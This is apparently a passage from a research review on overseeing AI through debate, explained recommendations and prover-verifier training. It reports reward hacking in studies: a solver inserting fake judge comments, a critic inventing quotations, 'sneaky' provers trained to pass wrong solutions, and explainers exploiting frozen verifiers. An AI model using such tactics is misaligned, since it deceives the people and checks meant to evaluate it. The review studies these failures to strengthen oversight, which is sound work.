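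The judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiment could also see the whole problem and the proposed solution. In the two pairs where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, so it could add little. One judge also worked through the problem itself less often when there was a critic. In the responses that the researchers reviewed, it did so in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, when it mostly summarised what each side had written.

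A single critique, written before any back-and-forth, gave the judge all the measurable benefit of the full debate. Five pairs of models are too few to establish a rule, and the explanation has already changed slightly. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal), a later account that adds maths problems, describes the condition as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

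Debate can therefore be useful even without hidden information, but only if the judge can check what the critic points out. The saver could check a missed date or a contradiction between two paragraphs, but not a claim about how many borrowers will default.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Some arguments, which researchers call obfuscated, are too long for the honest side to find the error in them. This happened in the 2020 physics debates that Christiano helped to run. Suppose an adviser supports the lending fund with a calculation in 200 steps, one of which is wrong. A rival may know that the conclusion is wrong but not which step contains the error. If it challenges a step at random, it will pick a sound one 199 times out of 200, and the judge will see the adviser defend that step successfully.

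The experiments with hidden stories can hardly test this, because the arguments were short and the evidence was a quotation. But a milder version of the problem appeared in Khan and colleagues' experiment. In 26% of the failed debates, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it depended on large inferences or guesses beyond the text.

One proposed reply is to have the debaters split a complex question into simpler ones until the judge can handle each part. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, presents a version meant to stop a debater from winning with arguments nobody can untangle. The work is theoretical and doesn't show that a person with one evening could follow the process, or that questions like the saver's can be divided this way.

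### Judges with predictable weaknesses

Even a short debate can go wrong if the judge makes the same kind of mistake every time, because a debater can learn to cause that mistake. Researchers call this judge hacking. Voudouris and colleagues (2026), cited by Carro and colleagues, argue that such errors could let dishonest debaters win and that a jury with varied members might reduce the risk.

Khan and colleagues' model judges preferred longer arguments even when these were worse. The debates had word limits partly to keep length from deciding the outcome. The judges also sometimes believed quotations that the software had marked as unverified, despite instructions not to.

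Carro and colleagues also tested juries. When they combined people's votes after a debate, giving more weight to confident voters, the groups were right 65.3% of the time, compared with 45.8% before it. Discussing the debate did not improve individual accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

Panels of language models gave a less encouraging result. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge that alone held the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge that alone held the wrong answer gave it up only 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, judges in the minority abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones. The difference between the two kinds of panel was clear for panels of seven but not for panels of three. Copies of one model probably share many of its weaknesses, so adding more copies does little to protect against a debater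 that has found one of those weaknesses.

These debaters hadn't been trained to exploit their judges, and they argued positions fixed in advance. A trained system could search for claims that a particular jury misjudges.

### Debate as a training signal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, with the judge's verdict as the reward. A developer could use the critic only during training. The saver would then still read a single explanation, but it would come from a system that had learned to write for a reader looking for faults.

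In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model to win debates and found that the judge became 4 points more accurate. Training consultants to convince the judge brought no such improvement. These results fit those of Khan and colleagues, who selected among drafts instead of training the model.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far. (RLAIF is like RLHF, but an AI system gives the ratings.) A Gemini 2.5 Flash model learned to solve competition maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In the ordinary version, one player, Alice, wrote a solution and earned a reward r, the share of the judge's eight verdicts that went in her favour. In the debate version, a second player, Bob, wrote a critique before the judge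 gave its verdicts, and earned 1 − r. The same model learned both roles. The researchers used the known answers only to check progress, except in one comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

| Reward | Peak accuracy | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads Alice's solution | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge also reads Bob's critique | 74.7% | Stayed about level |
| Correct answer | 77.3% | Stayed about level |

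Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or from Bob. By 30% through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob present, Alice didn't develop the same tricks, although she still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

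The two-point difference in peak accuracy is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider the lack of a later decline more important. A developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they can't stop training at that point. Debate training also took longer to reach its peak.

The benefit depended on limiting how much the critic, Bob, could write. In early experiments without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won nearly every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training would normally produce this kind of judge hacking. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented it but left Bob less room to explain subtle errors. They also describe another team's similar experiment on easier maths problems, in which the solutions became more accurate even as the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

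In most of these runs, Bob was told to be an honest broker and confirm Alice's solution whenever it was correct. Early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded anything, whether he was told to be honest or to make the strongest case against Alice, because the reward had overridden his instructions. When the researchers made the judge even weaker, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and put his accusations in capital letters. Allowing Alice to reply made this judge more reliable, but she also started using bold type and making accusations.

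In another experiment, the researchers rewarded Bob for the truth. He learned to decide whether solutions were correct reasonably well when that was his only task, but he improved only slowly when he had to convince the judge of the correct verdict, possibly because the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent to learn from.

Kenton and colleagues used no human judges, and maths problems have definite answers, unlike most questions on which people want advice. Their results suggest that a hostile critic can make the first explainer's answers more reliable without becoming honest itself. If the developer trained the saver's system this way, the saver might get a better plan, but she would have little reason to trust the critic's list of faults if she saw it too.

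## Explained recommendations in innovation screening and skin diagnosis

In most of the debates and consultancies, researchers gave the explainer a side to defend or a reward for winning. Two large studies of practical decisions used AI advisers that had neither. In one, people chose which health projects deserved further review, and in the other they diagnosed skin conditions.

### Screening proposals for a health challenge

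MIT Solve runs yearly competitions for projects with a social purpose and offers up to $1 million in funding. For *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) had 228 people (72 experts and 156 members of the wider community) screen 48 real proposals from MIT Solve's 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. Each screener used a standard list of criteria to decide whether a proposal was good enough to go on to the next round. Screeners could judge some criteria from the facts in the application, while the others were matters of opinion.

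GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each proposal and named the criteria behind any failure. Each screener evaluated randomly chosen proposals under two of three conditions: no AI, the recommendation alone, and the recommendation with a written rationale. GPT-4 generated the rationales the same way it generates any other text, and Lane and colleagues warn against treating them as an account of how the model reached its recommendation.

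GPT-4's recommendation had a large effect even without a rationale. Screeners who worked alone agreed with GPT-4 54% of the time, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology company's summary of the study. Screeners who saw its advice agreed about 75% of the time, whether or not they read a rationale.

The rationales made screeners especially likely to follow a recommendation to reject, which those averages don't show. If average agreement really was the same with and without rationales, screeners must also have followed recommendations to pass slightly less often with them.

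### How the conclusions changed

The researchers have described this experiment in at least three versions, and their view of the rationales has become more negative each time.

| Version | Recommendation alone | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 draft | More rejections than without AI | More rejections than without AI, and closer agreement with GPT-4 on matters of opinion |
| 2025 conference paper | Better decisions than without AI | Better decisions than without AI, but no better than with the recommendation alone |
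| 2026 abstract | Better decisions than without AI | No improvement in decisions, and many more good proposals rejected |

The main findings in the 2024 draft covered what screeners decided, but not whether those decisions were right. With AI, screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on subjective grounds, they followed it 12 percentage points more often if they could read its reasons. When the grounds were objective, seeing the reasons made no significant difference. The draft already warned that a confident rationale could lead people to accept advice uncritically, but it was still fairly hopeful in suggesting that AI could standardise the objective part of the work while people kept the final say on the rest.

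The conference paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covered 3,002 decisions and also assessed their quality. Screeners made better decisions with AI than without it, but adding rationales brought no further improvement. The newest abstract, published with the announcement of a November 2026 talk in the TECHNIS seminar series, reports that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without a rationale.

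All three versions describe 228 people and 48 proposals, so the change presumably comes from the analysis. The last two both report that the reasons did not improve the quality of decisions. The claim that the reasons cancelled the benefit of the recommendation is newer and less certain.

The researchers also changed their account of how people corrected GPT-4. In 2024, they tracked mouse movements and found that screeners who clicked more on an objective reason for failure were more likely to overrule GPT-4, particularly when they had a rationale to read. That suggested healthy scrutiny. The 2026 abstract instead reports that rationales suppressed "productive overrides", in which a screener rejects wrong advice. Both findings could be true. The clicks showed only which screeners overruled GPT-4, and people who already doubted a recommendation may have clicked more to find grounds for rejecting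 it.

### The cost of rejecting a good proposal

A screener who agrees with GPT-4's recommendation to fail a good proposal has accepted a bad action, even though rejecting the proposal looks cautious. Screeners made this mistake more often when they saw rationales, but they passed fewer weak proposals. They seem to have raised their threshold for passing proposals without getting better at telling good ones from weak ones.

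At this stage, passing a weak proposal takes up a few hours of somebody's time in the next round, where the reviewer can still reject it, but rejecting a good one removes it from the competition. Nobody will probably find out that it was good, so the screeners get no feedback that would help them learn to distrust the advice.

Overall accuracy would hide this problem. Lane and colleagues mention that venture capital firms consider about 101 opportunities for each deal they close. If only that deal was worth making, a firm that rejected every opportunity would be right about 99% of the time.

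Okoone reports that the researchers attribute the pull towards rejection to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good. The set-up may have added to this pull, because GPT-4 had to name the criteria behind a failure, which gave screeners a ready-made reason to reject.

It is somewhat uncertain which decisions were mistakes, because the benchmark was the opinion of four experts. According to the 2024 draft, the quality of a creative idea can be hard to measure even after someone has carried it out. An unusual proposal that the experts disliked might have been excellent. The trial also had fewer participants than the roughly 400 planned in its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register their experiments.

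### Lay people judging moles

Correct answers are better established in medicine than in innovation screening. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to look at photographs of skin and say whether each showed a melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. Half of the images showed melanomas. An image classifier gave its own answer with a confidence level. The researchers chose the images so that the classifier was right on exactly 10 of the 12 that each person saw.

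One group saw only this prediction. A second also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the classifier, and a third saw similar images with the same diagnosis. The fourth read an explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret pictures.

On average, AI raised people's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, still well short of the 83.3% they would have scored by always following it. The gains and losses depended on what came with the prediction:

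| Shown with the prediction | Change when AI was right | Change when AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

Written explanations helped most when the classifier was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. They made its prediction about one and a half times as influential in both cases.

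By a rough calculation, this did little for people's judgment. If they started at 69.7% accuracy both on the images the classifier got right and on those it got wrong, then with the prediction alone they would have agreed with right predictions 78% of the time and wrong ones 45% of the time. With the written explanation, the rates would have been 83% and 51%. Sensitivity (d′) is about 0.9 in both cases, slightly below the 1.0 for people without help. If the classifier's mistakes were on images that people also found harder, all three sensitivities would be lower but would compare in much the same way.

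At these rates, a written explanation leads to more correct answers than a prediction alone only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time.

Most of the improvement was on harmless moles, where accuracy rose by about 11 points. Since moles made up half of the images, accuracy on melanomas can only have risen by about one point. The AI helped people avoid false alarms but hardly helped them find cancers, and missing a cancer is much worse than raising a false alarm.

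GPT-4V's explanations misled people. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely described signs that weren't in the picture, but often relied on signs that were only partly present or hard to make out. In one case, the classifier had mistaken an abnormal but benign mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V explained the diagnosis by saying that one half of the mole did not match the other in shape. Asymmetry is on the checklist that doctors use for melanoma, and a reader who looked back at the photograph could see some. But abnormal benign moles can be asymmetrical too, so the asymmetry was much weaker evidence of melanoma than it seemed.

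Three dermatologists rated every explanation for correctness and for how much it would help with a diagnosis. When the classifier was right, written explanations helped lay people more than visual ones did. The advantage was clearest among explanations the dermatologists had rated poorly, at about 12 points over heat maps and 9 over similar images. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* also reports that people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. This may be because a vague statement fits almost any photograph.

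When the classifier was wrong, written explanations also weakened the connection between how confident people were and how often they were right.

### Doctors with a harder task

The second experiment involved 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years in practice. They saw a photograph of a skin condition and entered up to three possible diagnoses, with the most likely first. The photographs came from a pool of 34 conditions, but the doctors didn't know which, and the text box could autocomplete the names of 445. The AI, a different classifier, was right on about 79% of the cases.

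Doctors who worked from the photograph alone put the correct diagnosis first 11.5% of the time and listed it among their three diagnoses 16.1% of the time. With AI, these figures rose by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points.

Written explanations helped the doctors least. The bare prediction improved their first diagnosis by about 26 points, and the prediction with a written explanation improved it by about 18. But there were only about 38 doctors per format, and a difference of this size could easily be chance (p = 0.27), so the study gives no good reason to think that explanations made doctors' diagnoses better or worse.

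Wrong predictions barely changed the doctors' accuracy, whatever the format. Xu and colleagues, whose study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, call the doctors resilient, and accounts of the study mostly repeat this. MIT IMES reported that incorrect assistance did not mislead clinicians, while Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reported that the effect of explanations fades "sharply, though not completely" with clinical training. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) was more pessimistic, suggesting that explanations might do more harm than good in some situations.

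But these doctors had very little accuracy to lose. If they were right about 11.5% of the time on the cases where the AI was wrong, following it every time would have lowered their accuracy on those cases by at most 11.5 points, compared with about 70 for lay people. A switch from one wrong diagnosis to another suggested by the AI would not show up in the results.

The doctors were less deferential than the lay people. If their accuracy didn't change when the AI was wrong, the overall figures imply that they put its diagnosis first in only about 39% of the cases where it was right, and included it somewhere in their list in about 71%. Many apparently treated it as one more possibility to consider. That is sensible when the AI's reliability is unknown, but it meant they often didn't follow good advice.

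In an earlier study by Groh and colleagues, doctors used an AI system that was right only 47% of the time, and the gap between their accuracy on light and dark skin widened. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors may adopt wrong predictions when the AI is less accurate, especially on harder cases.

Written explanations did help doctors in one fairly clear way, by making their confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with written explanations (p = 0.018 for the difference). Even when the AI was wrong, written explanations improved this match, while the other formats made it worse. This could matter a good deal in practice, because a doctor who knows which diagnoses are less reliable can order a test or refer the patient.

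### What an expert does with an explanation

The lay people and the doctors had such different tasks that comparing them directly shows little about expertise, so Xu and colleagues also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students. They classed people as "deferential" if they got cases right only when the AI did. The share of deferential people was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among doctors, after adjusting for other differences (p = 0.037).

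This is decent evidence that doctors are harder to mislead, but the measure mixes resistance to bad advice with diagnostic knowledge. Someone who couldn't diagnose those cases on their own counts as deferring to the AI even if they ignored it.

The same problem affects a finding about the lay participants. Those who were deferential were initially less accurate (65.8% against 72.5%), and Xu and colleagues conclude that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. That may be true, but the gap is less than one image in twelve. Each person saw two images that the AI got wrong, and anyone who misjudged both from the start would probably be classed as deferential and have a lower initial score, which alone could explain the whole gap.

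Xu and colleagues suggest that expertise would help because a doctor uses the explanation to test a diagnosis they already have in mind, while a lay person uses it to form a belief. They didn't test this directly, but it is consistent with Bayes' rule. To learn anything from "the border is irregular", a reader has to know how often harmless moles have irregular borders. A dermatologist knows roughly, and will also look for signs that the explanation left out. A lay reader can only look at the photograph, see that the border seems irregular, and take this as confirmation.

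Xu and colleagues suspect that naming a feature may change how people see an ambiguous picture. If it does, looking again makes the problem worse.

In Lane and colleagues' 2024 draft, rationales swayed experts as much as everyone else, which seems to contradict all this. But the experiment counted anyone affiliated with MIT Solve as an expert, including its employees, reviewers and financial sponsors. They knew the competition but did not necessarily know whether a particular clinic or device would work. The rationales also swayed screeners on subjective criteria, where there is little to test a reason against. On objective criteria, which screeners could check against the application, the rationales had no detectable effect on experts or anyone else.

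So the ability to test the particular reason an AI system gives probably protects people, and a person's job title is only a rough sign of that ability. A doctor who recognizes a weak argument about a mole may be as easily misled as the saver when an AI system recommends a private lending fund.

### Seeing the advice first

If already having a view protects people, forming one before seeing the AI's answer should help. Xu and colleagues tested this in both experiments. Half of the participants made their own diagnosis, then saw the AI's advice and could revise. The other half made a diagnosis with the advice visible from the start, then reconsidered it with the advice hidden, so that everyone decided twice.

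Seeing the AI's advice first made no significant difference to final accuracy among lay people (p = 0.65) or doctors (p = 0.57). According to the preprint's abstract, however, both groups did worse on the cases where the AI was wrong if they had seen its advice first. Both results can be true because, with 10 right predictions and 2 wrong ones, a 1-point gain on the right ones would offset a 5-point loss on the wrong ones in the average.

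Seeing the advice first also seemed to make more people deferential. Among lay people, the deferential share rose by 8.4 points on average, which was not statistically significant. Among doctors who read written explanations, it rose by 19 points, but that is only three or four doctors, because splitting 153 doctors across four formats and two orders left about 19 in each group. Xu and colleagues call their results "clear evidence" for letting clinicians decide first, which is too strong for these numbers.

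Other research makes the advice more plausible. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) argues that explanations fail to prevent over-reliance because people mostly use mental shortcuts instead of working through the explanations. It tests ways to make people stop and think, such as asking them to decide before they see the AI's decision. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* reports that such measures significantly reduce over-reliance compared with showing the AI's advice and explanation upfront, but that people like the system less and may need more time.

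Unlike the saver, the participants in Xu and colleagues' experiments also had relevant knowledge of their own. Doctors drew on years of seeing patients to make their first diagnosis, and even the lay participants, who had read a tutorial about moles, were correct about 70% of the time.

### Explanations that nobody had selected

Neither study optimised its explanations for persuasiveness. GPT-4V wrote each of its explanations in one attempt, and Xu and colleagues did not select or refine them, although they acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes Lane and colleagues as writing that such narratives are often optimised for "linguistic fluency and persuasiveness". That describes how developers train language models in general, and nobody rewarded GPT-4 specifically for persuading the screeners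 at MIT Solve.

The results therefore can't show how much an explainer that had learned what convinces people would mislead them. They also can't show whether honest or useful explanations would have done better, because every explanation supported a single recommendation and neither study varied the style of argument the way Marusich and colleagues did.

Although GPT-4V was acting in good faith, it was explaining a separate classifier's answer, so it argued for melanoma or for a harmless mole depending on which label it received. It was like a consultant assigned an answer to defend, except that the answer was right five times out of six and GPT-4V had not been told to persuade anyone.

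Still, differences among unselected explanations suggest what selection would favour. The 2025 conference paper found that screeners agreed with GPT-4 more when its rationales were more persuasive and when its comments on different criteria were consistently positive or consistently negative. A system rewarded for agreement could easily learn to write such one-sided comments even when a proposal was strong on some criteria and weak on others. If vague descriptions of moles convince lay people, such a system would also learn to give them vague descriptions.

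Persuading doctors would take different reasons, because doctors can test many of the ones that work on lay people. A system trained on doctors' reactions would learn to use reasons that they can't test, or usually don't. Doctors' resistance to GPT-4V's first drafts is therefore only weak evidence about whether they would resist such a system.

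## Training explanations that a reader can check

A system that learns from people's reactions can keep using whatever fools them, because the judge in its training usually doesn't learn from its mistakes. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried training a model against a judge that did. A large language model solved maths problems and a much smaller one judged the solutions. The team then retrained the small model on wrong solutions it had accepted. They wanted solutions that people could check easily, which they call legibility.

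### Right answers that people couldn't follow

The problems were grade-school word problems. One asked how old Shawna's father is if Aliya is three, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and the father is five times as old as Shawna.

Kirchner and colleagues first trained a model from the GPT-4 family by rewarding it only for the right final answer. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

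The researchers then tested whether people could judge such solutions. Seventy-five people gave 15,983 judgments, with 45 seconds for each solution and no calculator or scratch paper. Half of the solutions they saw from each version of the model were wrong, and nobody told them whether their judgments were correct.

In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people could reliably tell the starting model's right solutions from its wrong ones. They were slower at checking solutions from the model trained for correctness, and they made nearly twice as many errors. The decline was worst on problems that the model often got wrong, where checking matters most. This training didn't reward the model for convincing anyone, but it didn't reward readable solutions either.

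Newer models seem to have the same problem. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg and Sridhar (2026) had weaker models finish tasks using incomplete reasoning from 12 stronger ones. Reasoning from the best-performing models was among the least helpful. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system optimised mainly for correctness. Mathematicians who read its proofs found them too dense for anyone outside the subfield.

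### How the game works

Kirchner and colleagues' remedy was a game between the large model, which they call the prover, and the small one, the verifier. Each round has four steps:

1. The prover writes many solutions to problems with known answers, some of them wrong.
2. The verifier learns from these to score right solutions above wrong ones.
3. The prover practises on other problems in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns the most for right solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it earns the most for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
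4. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, labelled right or wrong, and start again with fresh copies of both models.

A trick that fooled the verifier in one round is therefore less likely to work in the next, so the sneaky prover has to find another.

The reward depends on V′, which is the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role:

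| Solution | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Right, above-average score | +V′ | −V′ |
| Wrong, above-average score | −V′ | +V′ |
| Right or wrong, average score or below | −1 | −1 |

Kirchner and colleagues designed the prover's reward to put convincing the verifier ahead of being right, because training worked better that way. In the helpful role, the prover is penalized 0.3 for a wrong solution that scores 0.3 above average, but 1 for a right solution that scores below average.

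The prover is therefore still trained to convince, in both its helpful and sneaky roles. This training differs from the approval training that Wen and colleagues tested in two ways: it uses the known answer to penalise the helpful prover for convincing wrong solutions, and its verifier learns from attempts to fool it. If a sneaky prover can make a wrong solution look right by adding detail, the verifier learns not to treat detail as a sign of correctness. Ideally, only features that wrong solutions can't have remain convincing. Kirchner and colleagues prove that a perfect equilibrium of the game would satisfy the conditions for an interactive proof, but training real models doesn't guarantee reaching one.

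The researchers also tried a rule that put correctness first. The two roles then developed different styles, so the verifier could do well by recognising the sneaky style without finding any mistake. Under the rule in the table, the roles were also easy to tell apart after the first round, but by the last round a small classifier could distinguish them little better than by guessing.

Another version had no roles and rewarded the model only for the verifier's score, much like RLHF with a reward model that developers keep retraining. The verifier became somewhat harder to fool, but people's accuracy didn't change significantly. This result comes from a small pilot study with serious flaws, so it is only weak evidence that retraining the verifier isn't enough by itself.

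### How people judged the helpful and sneaky solutions

Over the rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, they judged them about as well as they had judged the starting model's solutions, although the prover solved many more problems than that model.

The researchers were surprised that this worked on people, since only the small verifier had taken part in the training. But the judges' test was fairly easy. The wrong solutions were the prover's failed attempts at correct ones, and with a few more minutes the judges, unlike the saver, could probably have found the answers themselves.

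People caught most of the sneaky prover's wrong solutions at first but fewer in later rounds. OpenAI gives two examples, both answers to the question about Shawna's father. In the first round, the prover multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. In the third, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, then did the rest of the arithmetic correctly and concluded that the father was 75. A reader who checked only the arithmetic would have found no mistake.

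The human results for sneaky solutions come from the flawed pilot. Only ten people took part, and they judged the rounds in order over about a month, so tiredness may explain why they did worse on later rounds. If the decline is real, training against a tougher verifier also taught the prover to mislead people. A developer would release only the helpful prover, but the same model plays both the helpful and sneaky roles, and only its instructions differ.

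### The cost in accuracy

OpenAI reports that the game improved accuracy half as much as training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% with the game and 80% with training for correctness alone.

They try to avoid this drawback by splitting the work, as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. One model, the solver, learns only to get the right answer. A second, the translator, rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it, and loses reward if it changes the answer. A sneaky translator argues for wrong answers, as in the original game.

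| Model | Accuracy on grade-school maths |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator barely reduced accuracy. But Kim and Lee didn't test whether people could judge its solutions more accurately. They also acknowledge that the ordinary game may have done badly partly because the prover couldn't reason privately before writing.

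Translation also creates a risk when the solver is wrong, because the translator must keep the wrong answer. If the saver's system chose the wrong fund, a faithful translator would still explain that choice clearly. Kim and Lee note in their proof that the translator then has the same task as the sneaky one, getting the verifier to accept something false. The reward they actually use doesn't favour the most convincing of these translations, but a reader still depends on the verifier to catch them.

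Rewriting can introduce mistakes too. *Danus* (2026) describes a system that builds long proofs from individually verified facts, then writes them up as readable papers. The results were usually correct, but the written reasoning often went wrong where the system had compressed several facts into one. The finished text now goes through the verifier again, which removes most of these errors.

Changing only the layout of reasoning may also help people check it better. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people found the exact step that was wrong 85.2% of the time with the best interactive format, compared with 66.1% with ordinary step-by-step text.

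### A verifier that falls behind

Kirchner and colleagues' main verifier was trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, the game became unstable and the prover wrote nonsense. One solution to the question about Shawna's father had him paying 385 dollars. A verifier as large as the prover didn't work either. The prover became accurate but hard to read, and the verifier never got harder to fool, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes. The researchers hadn't tuned the training separately for each size, so better settings might have helped.

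Larger verifiers were otherwise more robust. When the researchers trained new sneaky provers to attack a larger verifier, with a hundredth of the prover's computing power, none succeeded after the first round. Two of the three kinds of attack kept working on the smaller, main verifier until the fourth round.

As AI improves, a developer can replace a small verifier with a larger one, but the larger one is a worse stand-in for a person.

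A verifier can also fall behind because nobody updates it. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), a frozen verifier made more and more mistakes as the model it judged improved, and results on all five benchmarks were worse than when both kept learning. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) shows how quickly an explainer can exploit a frozen verifier. A search procedure repeatedly altered computer programs, keeping whichever version the verifier scored highest. Within about 15 steps, it had pushed the frozen verifier's score as high as it would go, while the programs' true score stayed at 0.178. With regular corrections to the verifier from real outcomes, the true score reached 0.297 and was still rising after 250 steps. It reached 0.869 with a verifier that made no mistakes, so updating the verifier helped but couldn't make up for its limited ability.

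Training both sides together can also reward bad solutions. *V1* (2026) describes a model that learns both to write solutions and to judge them. The model can earn easy rewards as a judge by writing empty or obviously wrong solutions, so *V1* trains it as a judge only on pairs with at least one correct solution.

Even a verifier that keeps learning has no guaranteed error rate. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers assess such models by average performance, which can hide systematic mistakes that a prover could exploit.

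### Problems without a known answer

The game needs known answers to train the verifier and to reward both roles. Kirchner and colleagues say the game will be less useful where such answers are too hard or expensive to collect. They suggest that legibility learned on problems with known answers might carry over to problems without them, but they trained on only one kind of problem and didn't test this. A developer could train the saver's system on questions about contracts and past investments and hope that its explanations of new ones would be just as easy to check.

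Mathematical proofs present a similar difficulty because they often have no final number to compare. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), experts scored each proof 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers trained a verifier model to predict these scores and list each proof's faults. The verifier could earn full marks by predicting a low score correctly but inventing the faults, so the researchers trained a second model to check that the faults were real. The second model's average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

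A generator then learned to write proofs that the verifier scored highly. It also had to assess its own proof. Before this training, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The new reward was

$$0.76 \times \text{proof score} + 0.24 \times \text{self-assessment score}$$

so the generator earned something for admitting a flaw, though it earned the most for a correct proof that it recognised as correct.

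As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder for the experts to find, so Shao and colleagues had the verifier examine each new proof many times. A proof got a low score if the verifier reported a serious fault enough times and other checks confirmed it, and was labeled correct if the checks confirmed no fault. These automatic labels replaced the experts in the last two rounds of training. They agreed well with expert judgment, Shao and colleagues found, but a proof would still enter the verifier's training data as correct if the verifier missed its mistake every time.

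Experts graded the final proofs for the hardest competitions. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. These scores are good evidence that a verifier can train a strong explainer without an answer key, but Shao and colleagues didn't test whether less expert readers could tell the system's good proofs from its bad ones.

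*LeanPRM* (2026) used Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to label every step of 10,634 proofs written in ordinary language, then trained verifiers on the labels. On four of five benchmarks, these verifiers did better than verifiers trained on a well-known set of human labels. The developers suggest that software tests or scientific simulators could supply labels in other fields.

Outside mathematics, *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) adapts the game to answering questions from evidence. One model searches for evidence, and another either answers from it or declines to answer. The sneaky searcher tries to supply evidence that is sufficient but difficult, so that the second model wrongly rejects it. This trains the second model to reject good evidence less often, whereas the saver's main danger is accepting a bad argument.

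### Answers that sound as reliable as they are

A reader who can't check an answer might still judge it well if it sounded confident only when it was right. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained a model to do this. Mistral-7B, a small model, answered 10,000 trivia questions ten times each. The researchers told another copy, playing a listener, to accept or reject each response based on how confident it sounded. They hid the answer itself so that the listener couldn't use its own knowledge.

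They then paired responses to the same question and trained the first model towards the better one, using this ranking:

$$\text{right, accepted} = \text{wrong, rejected} > \text{right, rejected} > \text{wrong, accepted}$$

Under this rule, persuading the listener to accept a wrong answer is the worst result. Training a model only for approval would reward that result.

Five people recruited online then judged answers the model gave to 100 questions before and after training. The researchers told them that the answers came from a teammate in a trivia game, and excluded cases where people already knew the answer.

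| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 (84%) | 30 of 37 (81%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 (76%) | 17 of 41 (41%) |
| Discernment | 8 points | 40 points |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.27 | 1.10 |

People accepted about half as many wrong answers and almost as many right ones. This is an unusually good result, because most explanations in earlier experiments either made people more willing to accept right and wrong answers alike or helped only a little. However, it comes from only five judges and about 40 wrong answers.

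Part of the improvement probably came from the model declining to answer. In a separate test on 1,000 questions, it declined 25% after training, compared with 1% before. It chose fairly well which questions to decline, since the untrained model had been right on only 33% of those and on 62% of the others. But the trained model answered only 45% of all the questions correctly, down from 55% before training.

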